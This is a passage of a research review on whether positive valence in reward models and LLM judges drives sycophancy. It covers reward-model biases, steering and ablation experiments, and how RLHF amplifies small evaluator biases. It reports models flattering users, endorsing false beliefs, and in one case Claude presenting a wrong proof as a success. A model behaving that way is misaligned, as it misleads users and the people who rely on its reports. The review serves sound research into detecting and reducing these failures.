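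The models were therefore responding to what the user had written, but they may not have represented it as an opinion. A preference for answers that repeat words from the prompt could have the same effect. Prompts in which the user rules out an answer ("I'm sure it isn't Paris") would help to test this, because answering "Paris" would repeat the user's word but disagree with the user.

### Flattering rewrites

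Flattery changes both an answer's tone and its agreement with the user. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators favour answers with more of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version back to normal. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, reduces the effect of any other changes that rewriting introduces.

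Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The researchers measured how often an evaluator chose the exaggerated version and how often it disagreed with the human majority. The disagreement rate, which they call miscalibration, averaged 39.4%. For the reward models, it was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked.

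People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and LLM judges about 75% to 85% of the time. The sycophantic versions were gushing rewrites, so these reward models seem unlikely to have a strong general preference for positive text.

The LLM judges' preference is harder to interpret. One sycophantic answer began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and called the benefits amazing. It praised the user, agreed with them and was enthusiastic about the subject, and a judge could have been responding to any of these. People could also declare a tie, which counted as not choosing the sycophantic version, so the comparison may overstate how much more the judges liked sycophancy than people did.

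The questions could help separate these explanations. All of them expressed an opinion, and some opinions were negative, such as the suggestion that modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. Agreeing with that view flatters the user but disparages the art. The published averages pool the questions, so they don't show whether judges favoured agreement as strongly when the opinion was negative. If the judges did, a preference for pleasant subject matter would be a poor explanation, though they might still be responding to the praise for the user.

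A reward model can also choose sycophantic answers at about the same rate as people but choose them in the wrong cases. If people choose the sycophantic version half the time and a reward model chooses it with probability q, without regard to what people prefer, they will disagree with probability

0.5(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.5

The reward models' miscalibration on sycophancy was 40.6%, only a little better than this. They poorly predicted when people would welcome flattery, though they did not especially favour it overall.

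### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. People had preferred the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one response used it, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. Although the imbalance for jargon is small, jargon was one of the features on which reward models and people disagreed most, which suggests training can turn a slight tendency in the data into a much stronger preference. In the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

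To correct the biases, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature, then trained the reward model on the chosen response paired with the rewritten one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

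Miscalibration fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, and jargon, by 17.1 points, but it rose for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this rise to overcorrection, because the reward models were already choosing sycophantic answers less often than people did. The increase is about four questions in a hundred, so it may not be meaningful.

The reward model may also have learned little about flattery from the training pairs. Each pair contained a better answer and a worse answer with flattery added, so the model could rank them correctly by quality alone. Pairing the same answer with and without flattery would prevent this.

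### The same text with a different opinion

In *From Constitutions to Control*, a study of rubric-based rewards, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models review poems and mathematical solutions after the user said they liked or disliked the text. Each review ended with a rating from 1 to 5. The framing gap is the average rating when the user approves minus the average rating of the same texts when the user disapproves. A model that rated everything 5 would have a gap of zero, so the gap measures how much the user's opinion changes the ratings, not how high they are overall.

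A rubric-based reward adds up separate scores for named behaviours, unlike an ordinary reward model, which learns a single score directly. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave, into 329 criteria. They used 89 of these in their experiments. The reward for a response is

r = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β₈₉g₈₉

where each g is a score on one criterion and each β is its weight. To estimate the weights, the researchers had a language model read the constitution and rank several responses to each prompt. They then chose weights that made these rankings as probable as possible, with the probability of ranking a response first proportional to e^r. With only two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

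The first version of the sycophancy criterion was based on features such as praising language, but the researchers replaced it because praise may be deserved. Under the new version, the grader obtains a new reply to the same request with the user's opinion removed, then scores how far the original reply moved from this one towards what the user wanted to hear. A separate criterion, "performative independence", covers movement in the opposite direction.

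The weights were estimated from the rankings of three models, each of which also graded the responses. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma therefore favored sycophancy in its rankings, even though the constitution it had just read discourages sycophancy.

A preference for positive reviews doesn't easily explain Gemma's weight. For each text, Gemma ranked reviews written to justify each rating from 1 to 5, once for a user who liked the text and once for a user who disliked it. A constant preference for praise would have pushed the weight up in one case and down in the other. But the weight was one of 89 estimated together from 800 rankings, only 200 of which concerned feedback on texts. When criteria overlap, one weight can partly compensate for others, so its sign is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of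 the rankings would be.

### Penalties and sign constraints

Because the reward is a sum of named parts, developers can change the incentive for sycophancy directly. Gaebler and colleagues used

r′ = r − βσ(g_sycophancy + g_independence)

where β sets the size of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the original reward. Including both criteria means that a model can't avoid the penalty by contradicting the user. For each of 1,000 texts, the researchers selected the review with the highest r′, then trained the model on the selected reviews.

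Larger penalties substantially reduced the framing gap in all three models. The gap also narrowed for written arguments, which were not in the training data. With the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in any existing comparison model, but it did not disappear. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to grading errors, since even a large penalty has no effect on sycophancy the grader misses.

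They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, which would have ruled out Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy. The penalties had similar effects in this version. A sign constraint alone stops the reward from favouring sycophancy but doesn't ensure that it penalises sycophancy, because the weight can still be zero.

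A small framing gap doesn't mean that a model has no preference for praise, because a model that learned to give every user a generous rating would also have a small gap. The training procedure may have slightly encouraged this, since it broke ties between otherwise equal reviews by selecting the one with the higher rating. Reporting the average rating along with the gap would show whether models became more independent or just more consistently generous.

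The study's materials would allow a more direct test of ordinary reward models. Gaebler and colleagues ran five such models on about 1,000 of the same reviews to see how closely the models' rankings matched the rubric's. Calculating s and m + p from the scores, separately for correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, would show how much of each model's behaviour depends on the user's opinion.

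### Positive emotions and sycophantic replies

The best evidence that valence plays a role comes from models that write replies. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a research post on LessWrong, suppressing positive emotion vectors such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

A harsh model can still be sycophantic. If a user thinks their good essay is terrible, a harsh model may tell them what they expect to hear. Reducing positive emotion in a model could therefore make it agree less with proud users but more with self-critical ones.

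*The Geometry of Yes* tested the same idea on Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, with 100 prompts about bad business ideas, delusions, pseudoscience and similar subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each reply as sycophantic or not, and separately as warm, neutral or harsh. Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards the average of "happy", "loving" and "proud" increased sycophancy and warmth in both models. Steering in the opposite direction made Qwen harsher at high enough strengths, but Gemma showed no harshness at any strength tested.

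The post then tested whether the cause was positive emotion itself or an accompanying desire for approval. It used a "compliance" vector built from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. This vector raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma, but it overlapped heavily with positive valence (0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma). To separate the two, the post removed each vector's component along the other.

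Without the part the two vectors share, the positive-emotion vector still increased sycophancy, but the compliance vector did not, although replies stayed warm. The post calls this a reversal, but in Qwen sycophancy fell by only roughly two percentage points, to about 18%. The safer conclusion is that the full compliance vector increased sycophancy mainly through the part it shares with positive emotion.

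The warm but less sycophantic replies also show that warmth alone isn't enough to produce sycophancy, and they make it less likely that the judge was just labelling warm replies as sycophantic. But some of the prompts can't distinguish sycophancy from positivity, since agreeing with someone about their bad business idea also means praising it. Steering the model on prompts where users criticise their own good work would be more informative. If positive emotion made a model more likely to reassure those users, it would be increasing approval of the work rather than agreement with the user.

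Other results make the link with valence less certain. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sun and colleagues found that arousal had more consistent effects on sycophancy than valence did. Training on preferences also doesn't always make a model more cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the later stages of Claude's training made vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active.

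### Separate directions for praise and agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that praise and agreement mostly don't share an internal direction, which suggests that sycophancy is not a single preference for positive replies. The researchers computed difference-of-means directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual claims that the models could check, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 is 5.

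In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Steering towards agreement with false claims changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed no other behaviour by more than about 1 point on average. Steering towards praise in Llama 3.1 8B changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and the rate of the more affected kind of agreement by 7.9. Removing the praise directions left both kinds of agreement as easy to detect as before.

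The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker. Before steering, Qwen agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards false agreement therefore could not have raised true agreement much further, and steering away from true agreement could not have reduced false agreement much, so some of the apparent independence was inevitable. The separation was less clear in a harder test, where Qwen agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering.

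The directions for true and false agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. This need not mean that the model has a special mechanism for sycophancy. Suppose hidden states contain one feature for agreeing with the user, of strength a, and another at right angles to it for being correct, of strength t. If all four combinations of the two are equally common, the similarity between the directions is

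(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

This is 0.99 when t is about 7% of a, and 0.07 when t is about 93% of a. The directions could therefore separate simply because the model computes in its middle layers which claims are true. These results would also fit an ordinary tendency to agree that is too weak to override the truth in most cases.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also found that a direction intended for sycophancy captured agreement in general. Steering against the direction reduced agreement with correct claims about difficult facts, by 30% with a neutral prompt and 3% with a casual one. The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time with the casual prompt, 5% with the neutral one and 2% with one addressed to an expert. A constant preference for positive replies would not produce such a large difference.

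### How much valence can explain

Valence could explain much of the LLM judges' preference for flattering rewrites. The judges chose these rewrites about 25 to 35 percentage points more often than people did. This gap is a rough upper limit on the effect of positive wording in that test, since some of it may come from agreement. Reward models also favoured a user's wrong answer, which valence can't explain because those answers were no more positive than the correct ones, so the models must have been responding to what the user said.

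These figures come from different tests, so they don't give the share of sycophancy that valence explains in any one evaluator. But they suggest that removing a valence direction from a reward model would at most reduce flattery, and would leave much of the model's agreement with mistaken users intact.

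## How can valence be told apart from features that correlate with it?

A direction can predict valence, and steering along it can change a model's behaviour, even if it doesn't represent valence or matter much to what the model normally does. To check whether it represents valence, researchers need examples in which valence varies separately from the features that usually accompany it. They also need to delete the direction, as well as add it, to see how much the model normally relies on it. Most of the evidence comes from models that were choosing moves in a maze, classifying sentiment or solving problems. The closest experiments on reward models removed directions for other biases, not for valence.

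### Why steering and removal can disagree

Suppose an output depends on a feature p with weight k. Steering adds an amount a of p that the researcher chooses, so it changes the output by k·a. Removal deletes whatever amount of p is already there. If researchers compare two inputs, such as good news and bad news, that contain amounts p₁ and p₂ of the feature, removal changes the gap between the outputs by k(p₁ − p₂). Steering with a large enough a can therefore have a large effect even if p hardly differs between the two inputs.

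Removing a feature can also fail to show that it matters, because the model may still hold the same information in other directions, layers or tokens.

When removal does change behaviour, the cause may be how much of the hidden state was deleted. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen2.5 models label tweets as positive or negative. Removing the seven-dimensional space spanned by eight emotion directions lowered accuracy by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point. But removing the emotion space also deleted 4.7% and 8.1% of the hidden state's squared length, compared with 0.8% and 0.35% for the random dimensions.

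Khan and colleagues then scaled down the emotion removal until it deleted the same amount as the random removal. On tweets, it lowered performance by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than random removal did in the two models. On film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models, which could be chance. This comparison probably understates the effect, because deleting a fraction β of a component deletes β² of its squared length, so the matched version removed only about 40% of the emotion component in one model and 20% in the other. A better control would remove other directions along which hidden states vary just as much.

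*Nine Emotion Centroids* reports bigger effects on film reviews. Removing its valence axis at every layer lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88. However, the answers came from a separate classifier trained on the models' unaltered hidden states. The drop shows that the classifier depended on the axis, but the models' own answers might not. Steering by adding the axis changed the sentiment of text from Llama and Mistral models but not from Qwen or Gemma models, even though removal had its largest effect in a Qwen model.

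### Features that can pass for valence

Earlier sections described two features that could be mistaken for valence. The valence–assent axis may represent the verdict the model is about to give, and the trait vectors that Wu and Henriksson added to graders represent a whole persona as well as its mood.

Confidence can also be mistaken for valence. Jiang and colleagues found a value axis in Qwen3-8B that raises the probability of Chinese words for "bonus points" and "go further", which alone might suggest that the axis represents positivity. But growing confidence better explains what happened when they trained Qwen on a set of mathematics or science questions: the value of correct answers rose for new questions from the same set but not for a different mathematics test.

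Arousal is hard to exclude because strongly positive or negative emotions are often also intense. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reviews Anthropic's published tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In those tests, the activity of emotion probes on tasks that models preferred correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, the main emotional direction in a model of brain recordings placed joy and fear on the same side and separated positive from negative little better than chance.

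Steering can also damage fluency. Raters gave a model's text an average coherence score of 8.45 out of 10 when Choi and Weber steered the model towards joy, but only 2.43 when they steered it towards anger. A judge steered towards anger might therefore give strange scores because steering has disrupted it, regardless of what the direction represents.

Peiris also suggests, more broadly, that emotion vectors may reflect the kind of situation a model is in, such as having few options left. If so, they match emotions only because people describe situations in emotional language. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" vector rose, then fell when it settled on a trivial approach, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris takes this as evidence for the situational view, since Claude had achieved nothing.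 But the vectors would also change this way if they tracked emotion and Claude had mistaken the proof for a success.

### Finished answers and good answers

A direction that seems to separate good work from bad may instead separate finished work from unfinished work. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues ran into this problem while looking for features of good reasoning (*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, 2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts from public reinforcement learning records.

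The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. It is near 0 when they overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 on a two-dimensional map made from only the features that individually separated the groups. Much of that rise came from selecting features for the separation that the score measures.

A simple classifier that saw only the words, not the hidden states, separated high-reward from low-reward attempts with an AUC of 0.75 on new examples. Three facts about form gave an AUC of 0.70: the answer's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it put a final answer in a box. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of high-reward attempts and 69% of low-reward ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the two groups at all.

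Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the word-based classifier did about as well after they deleted the wording that marks a final answer. Some of the remaining difference could come from subject matter or real quality. They did not steer or remove any features, so the study doesn't show whether Llama uses them.

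A valence direction built from highly and poorly rated answers would have the same weakness. If the highly rated answers are more often complete, removing the direction could make a reward model worse at detecting incomplete answers.

### The same outcome with and without a warning

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the question of whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Li and colleagues applied this idea to a direction for good and bad outcomes, using four kinds of evidence:

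- Convergent validity: the direction should give the same reading when the same outcome is expressed differently.
- Discriminant validity: features that are supposed to be irrelevant should not affect the reading.
- Nomological validity: the reading should relate to other quantities, such as future reward, as the theory predicts.
- Causal validity: the model's behaviour should depend on the direction, not merely respond to steering.

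In their text maze, a model made 15 moves on an 11-by-11 grid. One kind of tile added 15 points and another subtracted 15. Partway through, an unavoidable wind carried the model to one of these tiles. In half the runs, a message three steps earlier announced which tile it would be. Each of these runs was paired with an unannounced run that had the same wind and destination. Afterwards, a receipt stated the change in score as a number or in words. By then, the model had received the same outcome in both runs of a pair, but in one run the earlier message had already revealed it.

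Li and colleagues fitted the direction on some mazes and tested it on others. To measure how well it transferred, they calculated

(AUC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUC in the original condition − 0.5)

A value of 1 means the direction kept all of its above-chance accuracy, and 0 means it kept none.

| Model | Number to words | Announced to unannounced | Announced to unannounced, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
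| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The direction kept at least 0.87 of its accuracy when the receipt changed from a number to words, though transfer from words to numbers was weaker (0.37 to 0.88). It kept only 0.24 to 0.55 when transferred from announced to unannounced outcomes. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction doesn't simply measure how good the outcome was.

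In every model except GPT-oss-20B, part of that loss arose because unannounced outcomes were harder to read from the hidden states, even with a direction fitted to them. The adjusted column, calculated from the published AUCs, accounts for this by comparing the transferred direction with the fitted one. After this adjustment, three of the four original models still lost about half, but Gemma lost nothing. Gemma's figures are unreliable because its direction started with an AUC of only 0.579.

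To see which information mattered, the researchers edited transcripts of announced runs that had no receipt. Swapping the good and bad announcements removed the gap between good and bad outcomes and slightly reversed it. Swapping the reports of where the model had landed removed only 18% of the gap. But the announcement had an advantage, because it was the only sentence in these runs that revealed the reward.

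A history effect means the direction can't be used as a plain record of outcomes, but it could still represent some kind of valence. People feel an expected loss differently from a sudden one, and some theories of emotion treat expectation as part of the feeling. Similarly, an LLM judge's internal reading might differ depending on whether it was told in advance that an answer had failed or found the same error itself.

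Tests of whether the direction behaved as theory predicts for valence gave mixed results. As an announced event approached, the gap between good and bad readings grew in three models and shrank in Gemma. The direction also added little to predictions of how many points the model would later earn. In Qwen3-4B, it accounted for 3% to 4% of the variation that the full predictor explained, well under the researchers' 10% threshold, but this share rose to 30% to 38% after reinforcement learning in the maze.

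To test causal validity, the researchers shifted Qwen3-4B's hidden states in unannounced runs by the amount that a bad announcement normally shifts them. This changed only 3.8% of moves, though control directions had less effect. A shift six times as large changed about half of the moves. Removing the direction barely altered the model's response to announcements.

These results are more compatible than they first appear. A real bad announcement changed about 41% of moves, and a shift of natural size reproduced less than a tenth of that effect, so removing something that contributes so little should not change much. Steering appears to have large effects mainly at strengths the model never reaches on its own.

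Maze training made the model depend more on the direction. Li and colleagues removed outcome directions at three layers and measured the distance between the model's move probabilities after good and bad announcements. Removal reduced this distance by 1.8% before training and 19.3% after. The result comes from one training run, but it suggests that training on rewards can make a model rely on a direction it already had.

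Removal may also have had small effects because the researchers deleted the direction only at the token where the model chose its move, so the model could still use what it had stored about the announcement at earlier tokens. Berg and Kaiser changed models' choices by steering only this stored information, without changing the text. An experiment on evaluators should therefore remove valence both while the model reads and when it scores.

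### An experiment that would settle it for a reward model

Fein and colleagues removed directions for length, uncertainty and position from five reward models. The same method would work for valence, given answers that vary merit and content valence independently. For each question, researchers would write a correct and a wrong answer, each in a pleasant and a grim version. Experts would label their merit, and other people would rate their tone. The researchers would then fit

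r = α_q + μm + κc + error

Here α_q is a baseline for question q, m is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and c is +1 for pleasant answers and −1 for grim ones. The valence slope, κ, measures how much tone affects the score when merit is fixed. The researchers would also measure agreement with the experts, which is how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. They should report both κ and κ/μ, the weight of tone relative to merit, because removal could shrink every score without changing that ratio.

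Researchers could build a unit valence direction v from separate texts, then remove it from the reward model's hidden states. Ignoring any rescaling, removing it from the final hidden state h changes an answer's score by −(w·v)(h·v), where w is the reward head's weight vector. Steering the final hidden state by adding av would change every answer's score by the same amount, a(w·v), so it could not change which answer scores highest. Removing v only from the final hidden state captures just valence's direct contribution to the score, so researchers would need to repeat the removal at all tokens in earlier layers.

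Each rival needs its own control.

| Rival | Control |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Build v from text the model only reads, and check that v doesn't separate correct from wrong answers of equal tone |
| Confidence | Use the same hedges in all four answers |
| Arousal | Write calm and intense versions of both tones |
| Fluency | Match the answers on rated fluency and on their probability under a language model |
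| Persona | Have a strict reviewer use pleasant words and a kind one use grim words |
| Task completion | End all four answers in the same way, then repeat with all four cut short |

The researchers should also remove other directions that delete as much of the hidden state as v does, including a direction for each rival.

Suppose, as an invented example, that μ is 1.2, κ is 0.4, and the difference between two scores varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1. A correct answer then leads a wrong one on average by 1.2 points if their tones match, 2.0 if only the correct answer is pleasant, and 0.4 if only the wrong one is. The normal curve converts these leads into rates of agreement with the experts.

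| Result (all numbers invented) | κ | Only correct answer pleasant | Same tone | Only wrong answer pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.4 | 98% | 88% | 66% |
| Removal deletes only a valence bias | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Removal also deletes merit (μ falls to 0.7) | 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| The scores don't depend on v | 0.4 | 98% | 88% | 66% |

Only the second row would confirm the hypothesis. In the third row, the valence slope κ also falls to zero, but the reward model has become worse at scoring answers, so the slope isn't enough by itself. The controls could also change the first row. If κ fell from 0.4 to 0.1 once all the answers used the same hedges, most of the apparent valence effect would have been a preference for confidence.

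Removing a pure valence bias could lower accuracy on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose the correct answer is more pleasant than the wrong one in 50% of pairs, equally pleasant in 40%, and less pleasant in 10%. Accuracy would then fall from about 91% to 88% once the bias was removed, because tone had been a useful clue. Researchers need the crossed set of answers to see that the bias has gone.

Fully removing a bias direction may not be the best setting. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence labels that reward models preferred and the models' accuracy. Removing the directions for those labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a related limitation of existing edits, which apply one fixed correction to a bias named in advance. If a reward model favours pleasantness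 in condolence letters but not in tax advice, a single correction will be wrong for at least one of them.

The researchers should also measure κ on answers they didn't use to design the removal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that this kind of correction is guaranteed to pass a test for the targeted feature when the test uses the same data as the correction. In practice, the answers that matter are those the altered model ranks highest. Fein and colleagues checked this for length by having reward models choose among 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts. Removal reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04.

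### Tests in the main studies

None of the main studies removed a valence direction from a model while it was grading. In the table, a study passes the steering test if the model's outputs moved as predicted.

| Study | Model's task | Rival explanations | Steering | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Scoring answers | Valence not tested | Not run | Passed for length and uncertainty, failed for agreement |
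| Wu and Henriksson | Grading | Persona not separated | Passed, no random controls | Not run |
| *Inside the Unfair Judge* | Grading | Other biases partly separated | Passed | Not run, but subtraction undid about half of each bias tested |
| Lu and colleagues | Judging opinions and facts | Verdict not separated | Passed | Not run |
| Jiang and colleagues | Judging its own mathematics | Passed for yes-saying | Passed | Not run |
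| Berg and Kaiser | Choosing a zone | Passed for visible wording | Passed in five of seven models | Not run |
| Gilg and colleagues | Choosing tasks | Passed for pleasant content in Gemma | Passed in Gemma, failed in Qwen | Failed |
| Li and colleagues | Choosing moves | Passed for wording, failed for history | Passed | Failed, partly passed after maze training |
| Khan and colleagues | Classifying sentiment | General sentiment not separated | Passed after removing neutral variation | Passed on tweets, failed on film reviews |
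| *Nine Emotion Centroids* | Reading film reviews | Arousal not separated | Passed in Llama and Mistral, failed in Qwen and Gemma | Passed, but only for an outside classifier |

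## What happens when a valence-biased evaluator trains or oversees other models?

Training can turn an evaluator's slight preference for positive answers into a strong one in the model that learns from its scores. This follows from the mathematics of RLHF, and researchers have observed such amplification for formatting and agreement with users, but not yet for valence. The best-measured problems with using models to oversee other models are that judges repeat each other's mistakes and accept false claims of success. Those results come from models grading or answering questions, and none isolates the effect of valence.

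### How training amplifies a small bias

RLHF rewards a model for high-scoring answers but penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while keeping the probabilities' total at 1, gives

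π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because Z absorbs it. If a judge's own low state reduced all its grades for a prompt equally, training would be unaffected. Differences in content valence between answers to the same prompt would not cancel in this way.

Let g be any feature of an answer, such as 1 if it is cheerful and 0 if it is sober. When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

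change in the average of g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, so any feature that correlates with higher reward in those answers becomes more common, whether or not it causes the higher reward.

Suppose cheerful and sober answers have equal merit, but the evaluator scores the cheerful ones 0.4 higher. The table shows how common cheerful answers become at the optimum.

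| Cheerful answers before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.4 means that people would choose the cheerful answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, that 60–40 preference becomes a 98–2 split in the model's answers. The simplified formula works well for β = 1, where it predicts a rise of 10 percentage points from 50%. For β = 0.1, it predicts an impossible rise of 100 points, so it is useful only when optimisation is weak.

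This can happen even when the less cheerful answer is better. In the earlier business plan example, the wrong but cheerful answer scored 0.2 higher when the weight on valence was 0.5. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. With no weight on valence, it would give that answer 0.03% of the time.

These figures describe the optimum, and real training usually stops before reaching it. Developers can also use an evaluator without training the model, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N). If the answers would otherwise score the same, this returns a cheerful one unless all N are sober. With four answers per prompt, the share of cheerful answers rises from 50% to 94%, however small the bonus. Other differences between answers would weaken the effect.

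### From 500 biased examples to a biased model

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced a bias from the preference data into a reward model and then into the models it trained. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, from which they had removed responses containing bold text or lists. They then added about 500 pairs in which only the preferred response had a list. When two answers differed only in having a list, the resulting reward model preferred the one with the list 77.5% of the time, up from 51.0% without the added pairs. Adding the same share of examples biased toward bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

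The researchers used these reward models to train 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They set β to 0.1 for DPO and started it at 0.01 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common RLHF algorithm). DPO increased the use of bold text and lists, even with the reward model that had seen no biased examples. PPO and a repeated form of DPO, which keep collecting scores on the model's latest answers, increased this formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

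A model can probably adopt a cheerful tone about as easily as bold text, so the same process could also shift valence, in a direction that depends on the evaluator. The study also compared 200 pairs of answers with and without an affirmative tone. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the affirmative version 88.75% of the time, while the reward model ArmoRM preferred it only 28.5% of the time. Training on ArmoRM's scores should therefore make a model's answers less affirmative.

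### When labellers favour agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies the same mathematics to users who reveal a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that endorse the belief, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over the endorsing and correcting replies. The exact change in p is

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Endorsement becomes more common whenever M₁ is larger than M₀. With weak optimisation, this happens when endorsing replies have the higher average reward. With strong optimisation, a few endorsing replies with very high scores can make M₁ larger, even if correcting replies score better on average.

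Under weak optimisation, the paper is right that a model with a confident grasp of the facts is largely protected, because p(1 − p) is close to zero for such a model. The conclusion does not hold in general. In the table above, a feature that began in 1% of answers reached 36% at β = 0.1.

The paper then gives conditions under which human preferences would create such a gap in reward. They depend on the log-odds that labellers prefer an endorsing reply to a correcting one, averaged over every possible pairing of the two. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labellers' choices and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the fit is only approximate, the average has to exceed a margin that grows with the error for the preferences to create such a gap.

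Endorsing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average, because mean reward depends on how strongly labellers prefer one reply as well as how often they do. If endorsing replies win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding, they win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the correcting replies have the higher mean reward.

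Labellers might favour replies that endorse a false belief because endorsement feels supportive, or because they hold the same belief. The first reason is close to a preference for positive valence, while the second is unrelated to tone. The paper conjectures, but does not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies, since they are more likely to share the prompt's misconception.

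Its experiments used factual questions with a user's mistake added, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. In best-of-N selection, increasing N made the chosen replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. A model was also more sycophantic after PPO training.

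This is good evidence that a gap in reward predicts which way behaviour will move. But it doesn't separate agreement from valence, because the researchers gave the model different instructions for the two sets of replies, and the endorsing replies may also have been warmer.

To prevent the increase, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief, where

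λ = max(0, β·log(M₁/M₀))

This produces the model closest to the ordinary result of RLHF among those that endorse false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. In the example with cheerful answers, the same formula gives λ = 0.4, which cancels the bonus exactly. The penalty would leave any sycophancy in the starting model unchanged, and the paper doesn't test the penalty in training. But it cites Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

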